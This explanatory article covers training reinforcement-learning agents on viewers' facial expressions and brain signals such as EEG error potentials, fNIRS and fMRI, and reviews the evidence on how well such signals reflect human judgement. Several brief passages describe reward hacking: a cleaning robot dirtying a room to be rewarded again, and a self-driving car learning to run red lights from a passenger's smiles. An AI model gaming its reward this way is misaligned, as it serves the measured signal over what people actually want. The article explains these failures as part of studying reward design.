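# Training reinforcement learning agents on facial expressions and brain activity

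## Bodily signals as a source of reward

Reinforcement learning from bodily signals trains a robot or software agent on the reactions of a person watching it. A camera, headband or cap of electrodes records the person's face, brain activity or pulse. A model converts the recording into an estimate of how well the agent is doing, and the agent learns from that estimate instead of, or alongside, a reward function written by a programmer. The method combines reinforcement learning with brain-computer interfaces and the automatic reading of facial expressions. Most experiments so far are small and take place in games or simulators.

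In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues had people watch a robot arm that was meant to put aluminium cans into a recycling bin. Viewers earned two dollars for each can and lost one dollar for any other object that went in. Suppose a viewer frowns when the arm drops in the wrong object. A neural network turns video of the frown into a low "positivity" score, which a learning algorithm can treat as a penalty for what the arm has just done. The viewers had not been asked to teach the robot and knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. In this part of the study, the arm followed movements fixed in advance, and the researchers used the scores to rank those movements from better to worse. Learning from live faces took place in a separate driving game.

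### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects on the table. The agent takes an action, such as turning a joint, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. In the sorting task the reward was +2 for a can in the bin, −1 for anything else in the bin, and 0 at all other times. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training consists of changing that policy.

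An arm that reaches for a can earns nothing until the can drops, so a good policy has to take account of more than the next reward. RL algorithms therefore maximise the discounted return, which adds up all future rewards but counts later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 to the return. Many algorithms also learn a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The action's advantage is its Q-value minus the return the policy would earn on average from the same state. An agent can learn from a person's reaction by treating it as a reward, a correction to a Q-value or an estimate of an advantage.

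Someone still has to write the reward, which is harder than it looks. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning, so it dirties the room again to clean it a second time. Rewards also tend to be sparse. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

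Experts face these difficulties too. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 RL practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must touch down between two flags. For each pair of recorded landings, five of them saw the return their current weights gave each landing and could check whether the one an expert preferred had the higher return. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences overall. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups were very small, and the task is much simpler than driving a car.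 In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the researchers behind eight driving papers described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

Language models have not removed the problem either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write rewards for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often brought its output no closer to that reward than giving it no description.

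### Feedback that people give on purpose

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot specify it. Explicit feedback uses this ability by having a person deliberately evaluate what an agent does, such as by pressing a button, giving a rating or choosing between two outputs. TAMER, an early algorithm, trained agents using button presses as the only reward.

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a person will prefer. Finally they use RL to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly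 with the reward model. Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The same formula works for two short clips of a robot or a game agent. RLHF is now one of several training stages for language models, alongside RL on problems whose answers a computer can check.

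People have to supply all this judgement, which takes time and attention. Poole and Lee note that learning Atari games from preferences took about 5,500 comparisons, and they expect harder environments to need more. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) add that sustained attention can overload the teacher, and that methods that depend on speech or movement can exclude people with speech or motor impairments.

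*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 robot studies and points out that giving feedback is an extra task for someone working next to a robot. In the paper's virtual-reality experiment, a robot moved around people, and the feedback they volunteered matched their sense of safety better than the feedback the system requested. Designers who prompt people more often to get more data therefore cannot expect it to be equally good.

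### Feedback that people give without meaning to

Implicit feedback is information about a person's evaluation, taken from reactions that the person did not intend as instruction for the agent. A smile is therefore explicit feedback if a researcher has asked the viewer to teach the agent with her face, as Cui and colleagues point out was the case in several earlier facial studies. Usage varies in the field. Poole and Lee use "implicit" only for visible social cues and call biological signals "intrinsic", whereas Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, also apply "implicit" to brain signals. The wider sense is more convenient for comparing facial expressions with brain activity.

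Bodily signals are an attractive source of reward because people produce them whether or not an agent learns from them. However, Cui and colleagues expect this implicit feedback to carry less information per minute than explicit feedback and to be harder to interpret. It also still requires the viewer's attention, because people don't react to an agent they are ignoring.

Psychologists commonly describe such reactions along two dimensions: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is to a person, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. Fury is unpleasant like boredom but much higher in arousal, and it can be as intense as elation, which has the opposite valence. A reward needs a positive or negative sign, so valence is the more useful dimension for training an agent. A sensor that picks up only arousal cannot distinguish a delighted viewer from an alarmed one. Even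 a perfect measure of valence would not always reflect the viewer's judgement of the agent, because a viewer may enjoy watching a clumsy robot fail, or feel miserable for unrelated reasons while the robot does excellent work.

### The sensors

A camera is the least demanding sensor for the person, who wears nothing but has to keep their face in view. It records movements of the face and head, and software can convert each frame into facial action units, which are coded movements of particular muscles, such as those that raise the lip corners. Reactions are only loosely timed to events. In Cui and colleagues' driving game, they tended to fall between 2.8 seconds before an event, when the viewer saw it coming, and 3.6 seconds after it.

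Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, with millisecond precision. Most work on training agents with EEG uses the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in the signal that follows an event the person perceives as an error. Poole and Lee place its negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and its positive peak 200 to 500 milliseconds after it. Set-up is slow, long sessions require repeated adjustments, and the wearer should move little because muscle activity contaminates the recording.

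Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light into the head and measures changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the blood response is slow. Santaniello and colleagues (2025) allow for a lag of five to seven seconds, during which a game agent may take dozens more actions. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has a similar lag and maps blood-oxygen changes throughout the brain, including deep regions that infrared light does not reach. The person must lie still inside a large, noisy scanner, so fMRI is impractical for someone working with a robot.

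Pulse and skin sensors are worn on the hand rather than the head. A finger clip shines light through the skin to track how blood volume changes with each heartbeat, and electrodes measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweat. Both signals change over a few seconds and mainly reflect arousal. The sensors are cheap and bother the wearer little, but the hand has to stay fairly still.

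### From a person's evaluation to a changed policy

With any of these sensors, information has to pass through the same series of links before it can affect what the agent does:

evaluation → bodily reaction → recording → decoder → learning algorithm → changed policy

The decoder is the model that turns a recording of the face, brain or body into an estimate of the person's evaluation or of the agent's performance. Any step between the person's evaluation and the agent's behavior can fail, even if the others work. A person may disapprove without showing it, or change expression for an unrelated reason. In the driving game, frowns tended to follow bad events, but smiles were frequent and weren't associated with good or bad events. A loose electrode or a viewer who turns away spoils the recording. Brain signals differ between people and drift within a session, so a decoder that works for one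 person or on one day may fail on another. The learning algorithm may attribute a late reaction to the wrong action. An agent can also score better on its task while doing it in a way the viewer never wanted.

Good decoding does not guarantee a better agent. In the 2026 fNIRS study, Santaniello and colleagues used one decoder's output in several ways to train a simulated robot. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference, whereas using it to adjust the Q-values sped up learning. The decoder's accuracy hardly mattered when its output was added to the reward, since the robot did about as well when the researchers deliberately corrupted that output. Poole and Lee describe one EEG method that helped agents even with weak decoding, at accuracies between 55% and 60%.

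An agent can also improve by training on a signal that does not reflect anyone's opinion of it. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) raised a simulated arm's average success rate from 22% to 37% by adding decoded error signals to its reward. Giving those signals too much weight lowered the rate to 14%. Results varied widely around each average. The EEG came from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody had watched this arm, so its improvement is not evidence that it came closer to what any viewer wanted.

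A related difficulty is that researchers cannot observe a viewer's evaluation directly, so they must train the decoder on substitute labels. Both fNIRS studies label the robot's actions by how far they depart from those of near-optimal policies. If a viewer approved of a slow, careful movement that those policies would have avoided, the training data would still mark it as poor. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match the participant's true judgement. Cui and colleagues reduced this mismatch by having viewers gain and lose money with the agent's score, which gave them a reason to care about what the score measured. This works in a laboratory with a known score, but learning from viewers' reactions is meant for tasks without one.

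Research on these signals has to answer three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is what a frown, an error potential or a change in blood oxygen indicates about a person's judgement of the agent. The second is how well a decoder can infer that judgement, especially for someone outside its training data. The third is whether agents that learn from the decoder's estimates behave better than agents that do not.

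## What facial expressions show about a person's judgement

Reading a judgement from a face requires detecting which muscles have moved and then interpreting the movement. Detection is a computer vision problem that keeps getting easier. Interpretation depends on how closely people's expressions match their feelings, which psychologists have disputed for decades.

### From movements to feelings

Most researchers describe facial movement with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It numbers each visible movement, called an action unit. Unit 4 is lowering the brows, unit 6 is raising the cheeks and unit 12 is pulling the corners of the lips. Units 6 and 12 together make a Duchenne smile, which many psychologists took as a sign of genuine happiness. The system itself has no codes for emotions.

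Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed how well people and software apply these codes. Expert coders agree with one another fairly closely, but they go through video frame by frame, which is far too slow for training an agent. Software matched the experts more than 90% of the time when the faces were posed, well lit and seen from the front. It did worse on everyday pictures. In a 2017 competition, 38 programs scored below 83% for accuracy and below 0.65 on a measure called F1:

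F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of real movements that the program finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A program that finds 60% of lip-corner pulls and is right about 70% of those it reports has an F1 score of 0.65. Accuracy scores are higher because most muscles are at rest in most pictures, so a program that never reported movement would usually be right. Computer vision has improved since 2017, so current software probably does better.

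Even perfect detection of action units would not show what they mean. Some programs apply rules that link movements to emotions, while others learn to estimate valence from pictures that people have labelled. If the labels come from onlookers, a high accuracy score means only that the software's output matches onlookers' judgements of how a face looks. To find out how the person felt, researchers usually have to ask, and people can misjudge or misreport their own feelings. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that could replace asking. For example, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry.

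### How often the expected expression appears

A scowl is a good guide to anger only if angry people scowl most of the time, which psychologists call reliability, and people who are not angry rarely scowl, which they call specificity. Barrett and colleagues found weak evidence of reliability. Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett later wrote in Scientific American that people in urban cultures make at least part of a scowl about 35% of the time when they are angry. Happy people often don't smile either. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile.

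Researchers know much less about specificity, because few studies report how often an expression appears without the emotion. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, and someone trying to follow what a robot is doing may be both. Even occasional false alarms matter if bad actions are rare. Suppose a viewer watches 1,000 actions and disapproves of 100 of them. She scowls at 30% of the actions she dislikes and at 5% of the other 900. She then scowls 30 times in disapproval and 45 times for other reasons, so a scowl means disapproval only 40% of the time. If she scowled at just 1% of the other actions, the figure would be 77%.

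In a later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols found similar rates. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. The average correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions most often studied do not reliably come with their predicted expressions.

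Defenders of the traditional view drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, pointed out that the link is up to 1.5 times as strong as the average effect in social psychology. They also objected that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different moments. They expected the link to look stronger with those studies included.

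The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in social psychology and is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But it also means that reported emotion accounts for only about 9% of the variation in expression, so any single reaction is weak evidence of what a person feels. The objection about comparisons within one person matters more for training agents than for the original dispute, because training an agent with one viewer depends on whether she is smiling more than she was a minute ago, not on whether she smiles more than other people.

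An agent also doesn't need to tell anger from disgust, because a reward needs only valence, and faces seem to be better evidence of valence than of specific emotions. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which babies scowled when a researcher took away a cookie. The researchers first called this anger, but members of the same team later tied such movements to distress in general. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* measured the electrical activity of facial muscles. The muscle that draws the brows together became steadily less active as people reported more pleasant feelings. The smile muscles were most active during pleasant experiences, but their activity also rose towards the unpleasant end of the scale. Lowered brows may therefore be a clearer sign of valence than smiles. Frowns were also more informative than smiles in Cui and colleagues' driving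 game.

### Smiles of frustration

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, showed how misleading a smile can be. They asked 27 graduate students to test a web form designed to be infuriating. The form repeatedly rejected the students' entries, then required them to solve nearly impossible picture puzzles. A message falsely claimed that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The students then had to explain to a camera why they had been so slow. Later they watched a video of a baby laughing and described a funny memory.

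About 90% of the students smiled while they were frustrated, although they reported strong frustration afterwards. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 15 employees of a large company to recall a frustrating experience and show their frustration. About 90% did not smile. People who act out frustration seem to show what they think it looks like, which differs from how their faces react when a form repeatedly rejects their answers.

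This difference made the software much less accurate. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier to tell frustration, delight and a neutral state apart, using both the face and the voice. The best one was right 88% of the time on the acted recordings and 48% of the time on the spontaneous ones, where always guessing "neutral" would have scored 38%. The two sets of recordings showed different people, which may explain some of the gap, but a test on acted expressions is clearly a poor guide to how a decoder will handle real viewers.

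Even actors portray emotions less uniformly than many emotion charts suggest. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 kinds of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate reliability and specificity.

Hoque and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of smile by how they developed over time. They measured the intensity of each smile in every frame, divided the smile into one-second pieces and gave a classifier the averages, peaks and slopes. The classifier sorted 92% of 34 clips correctly. Ten people who watched the same clips without sound sorted 69% correctly overall, and 54% of the frustrated smiles.

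That result is encouraging but tentative. The sample was only 34 clips, and the researchers held out one clip at a time rather than one person at a time, so the same face may have appeared in the training data. The delighted smiles also lasted nearly twice as long, at 14 seconds against 7.5, and the best classifier received each clip padded with zeros to a fixed length, so it could have relied partly on duration. An agent that acts several times a second would need to tell the two kinds of smile apart in much less than 14 seconds.

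Expression-recognition software agrees more often with people's own reports of their emotions when similar emotions are grouped together. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* compared such software with reports from students using a computer tutor, and the two agreed 75.6% of the time after this grouping. Agreement was 84% for happiness but only 7% for surprise, and it was higher when students reported strong feelings. A decoder may therefore work best at moments viewers feel most strongly about, and miss mild approval or disapproval.

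### Expressions as social tools

The students in the web-form experiment were alone in the room, so politeness to another person cannot fully explain their smiles. However, they were talking to a camera and knew that researchers would see the recording. Hoque and colleagues suggest the students may have been smiling for an imaginary listener, or to help themselves cope.

The psychologists Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli go further and treat facial expressions in general as ways of influencing other people, more than as displays of inner feeling. In their view, a smile may invite someone to come closer or play along, and a scowl may warn them to back off. In Crivelli's research, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat to attack, though Western textbooks label it as fear.

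If this view is right, an expression should change with the audience even when the feeling stays the same. Crivelli and his colleagues found this pattern in the winning judo fighters, whose smiles depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were. All eight Duchenne smiles in the first study came during a social interaction. In an experiment Fridlund published in 1991, people who watched a pleasant video with a friend smiled no more than people who merely believed a friend was watching it in another room.

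Supporters of basic emotion theory, which links each of a few emotions to a typical expression, attribute these results to "display rules", learned habits of hiding or exaggerating a natural expression around other people. The social-tools view also has a weakness, since an imagined audience could explain almost any smile that a person makes alone. But both camps agree that people's expressions change when others are present, which matters for an agent that learns from them. A viewer may smile at a clumsy robot to reassure it, or to share the joke with the experimenter, without thinking that the robot did well.

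It is harder to tell whether people show less to a machine than to another person. Hoque's students smiled freely at a computer, but in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), some participants in the first webcam recordings reported suppressing their reactions. The researchers then told everyone to use their faces expressively. Neither study compared a machine with a human audience. The instruction also made the reactions less natural, since participants knew they were supposed to communicate.

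### Differences between people

In one of the largest tests of the link between faces and feelings, Cowen and colleagues collected 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos. The average expression of everyone who watched a video predicted their average reported experience well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate. Some of the variation between individual reactions came from real differences in feeling, since one person can enjoy a practical joke that another doesn't. Cowen was affiliated with Hume AI, which sells software for reading expressions.

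These results suggest that facial expressions are more useful to an agent that can learn from many people. If hundreds of people watch the same clip of a robot, the agent may be able to infer a good deal about how the clip makes people feel from their average expression. A household robot with one owner could average many of that owner's reactions to similar actions, but this would not remove the effect of a consistent habit, such as smiling whenever something goes wrong.

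Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries, even when they went with similar feelings. A decoder calibrated on Americans could therefore misjudge how strongly a Japanese viewer feels. Only 61 people provided the Japanese data, compared with 1,332 who took the survey in English, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

People from different cultures seem to agree more on a face's valence, or how pleasant the feeling it shows is, than on the specific emotion. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2018) found little sign that the Hadza of Tanzania match faces to emotions as Westerners do. When Hadza participants heard a story and chose a face to go with it, they picked the predicted face more often than chance only if the alternatives differed from it in pleasantness. But this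 is evidence about how people read faces, not whether they read them correctly, and most people would also misread the frustrated students' smiles as pleasant.

Age has a less consistent effect. According to *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*, many studies found no difference in facial expressiveness between younger and older adults, while others found weaker or stronger expressions in older people. Even when younger and older people's faces move by similar amounts, their expressions may not match their feelings equally closely. The article discusses whether a looser link between expression and feeling might help older people cope with emotion.

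Average accuracy can also hide failures in particular groups. Software trained mainly on light-skinned faces may locate the brows and lips less precisely on darker ones, so developers need to check its errors by skin tone. Facial paralysis and Parkinson's disease can leave a delighted person with an almost motionless face. Better software cannot detect a movement that never happened, so an agent could easily mistake the stillness for indifference.

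### Mood, outcome and action

A smile may reflect the viewer's mood, her liking for the outcome or her approval of what the agent did. Only the last is a judgement of the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a woman is riding to the station in a self-driving car. The car runs a red light on an empty street, and she smiles when she catches her train with a minute to spare. If asked, she would say the car should never have run the light. The next day the car stops at the same light and she misses the train. She scowls, although she thinks the car did the right thing. An agent that took her expressions as rewards for its driving would learn to run red lights.

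Mood is the easiest of the three to deal with, because it usually changes slowly. A decoder can compare each expression with the viewer's average over the previous few minutes, which removes much of the effect of the new job but none of the effect of the train. To separate the outcome from the action, an experimenter would have to show viewers good decisions that turn out badly and bad ones that turn out well, and ask about the decision and the outcome separately. Cui and colleagues' payments did the opposite, because they tied viewers' reactions to outcomes.

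*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes appraisal theories, which hold that particular parts of an expression come directly from how a person evaluates an event. If so, lowered brows might show that something is blocking the person's goal. In the car, though, the red light blocks her goal and running it does not, so an agent trained on even this more specific reading would be rewarded for the wrong action.

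Few studies directly compare pleasant feeling with approval, but a study of music videos comes close. In *A Minimal Setup for Spontaneous Smile Quantification Applicable for Valence Detection*, Nascimben and Ramsøy (2020) recorded activity in the main smile muscle and asked viewers to rate each video's emotional tone separately from how much they liked it. Smiling was most closely related to the emotional tone. People can love a sad song without smiling, and someone watching a robot may likewise not smile even when it does exactly what she wants.

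## What brain activity shows about valence and perceived error

A viewer's brain responds to a robot even when the viewer's face stays still, so brain recordings might pick up judgements that a camera misses. But brain responses, like smiles, need interpreting. People often call such a response a "reward signal", which can mean pleasure, wanting, a reward prediction error or the detection of a mistake, and an agent would learn something different from each.

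### Four kinds of "reward signal"

Pleasure is how good something feels, and wanting is the motivation to get it. They usually occur together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated them in rats. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in part of the brain stopped feeding themselves but still licked their lips when researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Berridge concluded that dopamine matters more for wanting than for pleasure. Someone watching a slow robot may likewise badly want it to finish but feel no pleasure when it does.

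A reward prediction error is the difference between what happens and what the person expected:

prediction error = outcome − expected outcome

Suppose a viewer earns two dollars for each can a robot arm drops into a bin. At first she thinks the arm will succeed 10% of the time, so she expects $0.20 per attempt, and a success produces a prediction error of 2 − 0.20 = +1.80. Later she thinks it will succeed 90% of the time, and a success produces only 2 − 1.80 = +0.20. Once she is certain it will succeed, the prediction error is 2 − 2 = 0, so a success yields no signal even though she may still be glad of the money.

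An agent rewarded with the viewer's prediction error would receive less reward for the same good action as the viewer came to trust the agent. In this respect, a prediction error is less like a reward and more like an advantage, which compares an action with what the policy usually achieves.

Prediction errors also come in two forms. According to *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, signed errors rise when an event is rewarding and fall when it is aversive, whereas unsigned errors grow with how much the event stands out, whether it is good or bad. Researchers have found dopamine neurons that track each kind. In the example, a miss by the trusted arm gives a signed error of 0 − 1.80 = −1.80. The unsigned error is 1.80, the same as for the first surprising success, so an agent that received only unsigned errors could not tell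 the miss from the success.

Detecting an error means noticing that an action was wrong for its goal. This needn't involve much feeling, as when a proofreader spots a misprint in a text she doesn't care about. A viewer can also detect an error when the outcome is good. For example, if the arm lets go of a can too early but the can bounces into the bin, the viewer still earns two dollars despite having seen a mistake.

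### Reasoning backwards from brain activity

Most brain-imaging experiments put people in a known situation, such as winning money, and look for the regions that respond. A decoder instead has to infer the mental state from the activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. Speer, Keysers and colleagues note in *A multivariate brain signature for reward* (2022) that activity in a single region is a poor guide to a mental process, because most regions take part in several.

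False alarms matter here just as they do with scowls. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads:

odds of approval after seeing the activity = odds before × (how often the activity occurs with approval ÷ how often it occurs without approval)

Suppose a viewer approves of one robot action in four, so the prior odds of approval are 1 to 3. A brain region becomes active for 80% of the actions she approves of, but also for 40% of the others, because it responds to surprise and effort too. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so activity in the region raises the odds to 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance that she approved. If the region responded to just 5% of the other actions, the ratio would be 16 and the chance would be 84%.

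One remedy is to use a pattern of increases and decreases across many regions, since fewer mental states should produce the whole pattern than a change in any one region. Speer and colleagues trained such a pattern on data from 39 people who were winning and losing money in a reaction-time game. The pattern distinguished wins from losses with 92% accuracy in 12 new people who played a similar game, and with 73% accuracy in 1,084 people who did a different gambling task.

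### The 99% reward signature

In *A neural signature of reward*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier that told reward from punishment with 99% accuracy, on the same gambling task on which Speer and colleagues reached 73%. Participants in the scanner guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than five, winning $1 if they were right and losing $0.50 if they were wrong. The paper draws on 21 studies with 2,691 participants, but the researchers trained this main classifier on only the gambling study, using 392 people, and tested it on 98 others.

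The test was easier than that number suggests. For each of the 98 people, the researchers averaged the brain's responses to wins and to losses separately, then checked which of the two maps looked more like the pattern. Guessing would have been right half the time. An agent would need an answer after one action, from one noisy measurement, with no second map for comparison. The researchers tested the pattern on new people but used the same task, so the result is stronger evidence that brain responses to winning are similar across people than that responses to reward are similar across tasks.

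The other studies tested the pattern in new situations, and it did well whenever people saw on a screen that they had won something. It also responded when people saw a cue that they might soon win money, so it does not separate wanting from pleasure. The card game also does not separate pleasure from prediction error, since a win on an even guess is both pleasant and better than expected.

However, the pattern could not distinguish a sip of chocolate milkshake from a tasteless liquid. It also matched disturbing pictures more closely than neutral ones in about two-thirds of people. Chang and colleagues suggest that it partly reflects visual attention. A version limited to the brain's core reward regions avoided the mistake with the pictures and detected the milkshake 65% of the time, but its accuracy on the card game was only 81%.

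One check on whether the pattern is specific to reward looks less favorable than Chang and colleagues imply. The pattern was 10% accurate at telling stories from arithmetic problems, which means that it matched arithmetic more closely than stories in roughly nine people out of ten. Chang and colleagues count this as a failure to discriminate and therefore as a good sign, but a measure unrelated to the task should score about 50% in a choice between two maps. Unless most people find arithmetic more rewarding than stories, something other than reward was driving the result.

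None of these tests measured approval of another agent's behaviour. The closest was a game in which participants entrusted a dollar to a partner and learned whether the partner had shared the proceeds or kept them. The brain pattern distinguished the two outcomes, with an accuracy that the paper reports as 81% in one place and 92% in another. But participants also made money when the partner shared, so the result could reflect gratitude, approval or just the money. Similarly, if a self-driving car ran a red light and its passenger caught a train as a result, a pattern like this might well respond to catching the train rather than to how the car drove.

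Chang and colleagues also applied the pattern to 35 people watching a television drama in which an underdog football team wins. It rose and fell at similar moments in different viewers, which suggests it can detect reactions to other people's successes. The researchers caution that they would need to know how the viewers felt before calling this reward. They then filmed another 20 people watching the same episode and used their average facial movements to predict the brain pattern, with a correlation of 0.39. The movements that contributed most were cheek dimpling, lip parting and nose wrinkling, the last of which textbooks usually associate with disgust.

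### Unpleasantness and social meaning

An agent mostly needs a signal that it has done something wrong, so a general code for unpleasantness would be useful. Brain imaging suggests that one exists but accounts for only part of an unpleasant experience. Researchers exposed 55 people in a scanner to painful heat, painful pressure, disturbing pictures and nasty sounds, and asked how much they wanted to avoid each experience in future. One pattern of brain activity predicted the ratings for all four types, and four other patterns each predicted the ratings for a single type. The shared pattern alone explained between 21% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the type, and the specific patterns alone explained about as much.

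The shared pattern did not respond to pleasant pictures, so it was not just a measure of arousal. But it failed to detect the unpleasantness of recorded crying and gunshots, which comes from what the sounds mean rather than how they sound. Disapproval of a robot usually also depends on meaning, since seeing a can in the wrong bin is unpleasant only if the viewer knows where it was supposed to go.

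The brain also probably does not place everything on a single scale from bad to good. Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, showed 26 people positive, negative, mixed and neutral faces, sentences and scenes. Activity along the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, varied with valence, while separate parts of the amygdala responded to arousal and to negativity. A decoder with separate outputs for good and bad might therefore fit the data better than one with a single output. It could also represent a viewer who likes the result but dislikes how the robot achieved it.

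Yargholi, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *Valence of the scene context, not the people in the scene*, scanned people as they looked at pictures in which the setting and the behaviour could clash, such as mourners laughing at a funeral. Activity in visual areas reflected how pleasant the setting was but not how pleasant the people's interaction was, even in regions that specialise in faces and bodies. Only association cortex, which combines information from many sources, encoded the interaction's valence in a way that held across different pictures. A decoder that relied on visual areas might therefore register a pleasant setting and miss a robot's harmful behaviour in it.

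### What EEG records after outcomes and errors

One of the most studied EEG responses appears when people get feedback on their performance. According to *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, it peaks 230 to 330 milliseconds after the feedback, over the front and middle of the scalp. Researchers first described it as a dip after bad news and named it the feedback-related negativity. Many now think that much of it is a rise after good news that is missing after bad news, and call it the reward positivity. Both names refer to the same difference between the responses to good and bad outcomes.

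*Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025) measured this response in 13 laboratories, with data from up to 360 people. Participants saw their chance of winning (25%, 50% or 75%), chose one of four doors and learned whether it hid a small prize. The average voltage at the front of the scalp was 7.4 microvolts after a prize and 1.2 after no prize. Expectation made much less difference, with averages of 4.7 microvolts after unexpected outcomes and 4.1 after expected ones. The experiment repeated a well-known 2005 study that had found no effect of expectation, probably because it had only 17 participants.

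ErrPs are a family of similar responses to mistakes. When people make an error, a negative peak follows within about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and then a positive wave further back on the head. *Errare machinale est*, a review of these signals in brain-machine interfaces, links the positive wave to awareness of the error. Watching someone else make a mistake, which is closer to watching an agent make one, produces a smaller and later negative peak. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) puts this peak 130 to 300 milliseconds after the action, depending on the experiment.

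Most researchers trace these responses to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain face each other. Others suggest a wider area of the medial frontal cortex, and perhaps part of the temporal lobe for observed actions. EEG alone cannot identify the source, because many arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same voltages on the scalp. fMRI gives indirect support for a medial frontal source. *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* reports activity in the medial frontal cortex and the insula after a partner's errors in every condition of its experiment. But fMRI measures blood flow, which changes too slowly to show that this activity caused an EEG peak within the first third of a second.

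### Badness or surprise?

Errors in an easy task are usually rare, so a person who sees one sees something both bad and unexpected. An ErrP could reflect either, which matters when it is used to train an agent. If the signal marks surprise, a robot will receive a penalty for unexpectedly catching a falling glass but not for mistakes the viewer has come to expect.

Bellebaum's laboratory found a way to separate the two. Participants watched a man play a shell game in which he had to follow a ball hidden under one of two moving shells. They did not know that the man was fictitious. On some trials, the ball switched shells in a way that only the participants could see, so they expected him to choose wrongly. In the original version of the experiment, the negative peak was larger when he unexpectedly chose the right shell than when he made the expected mistake, which suggests that the peak reflects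 surprise.

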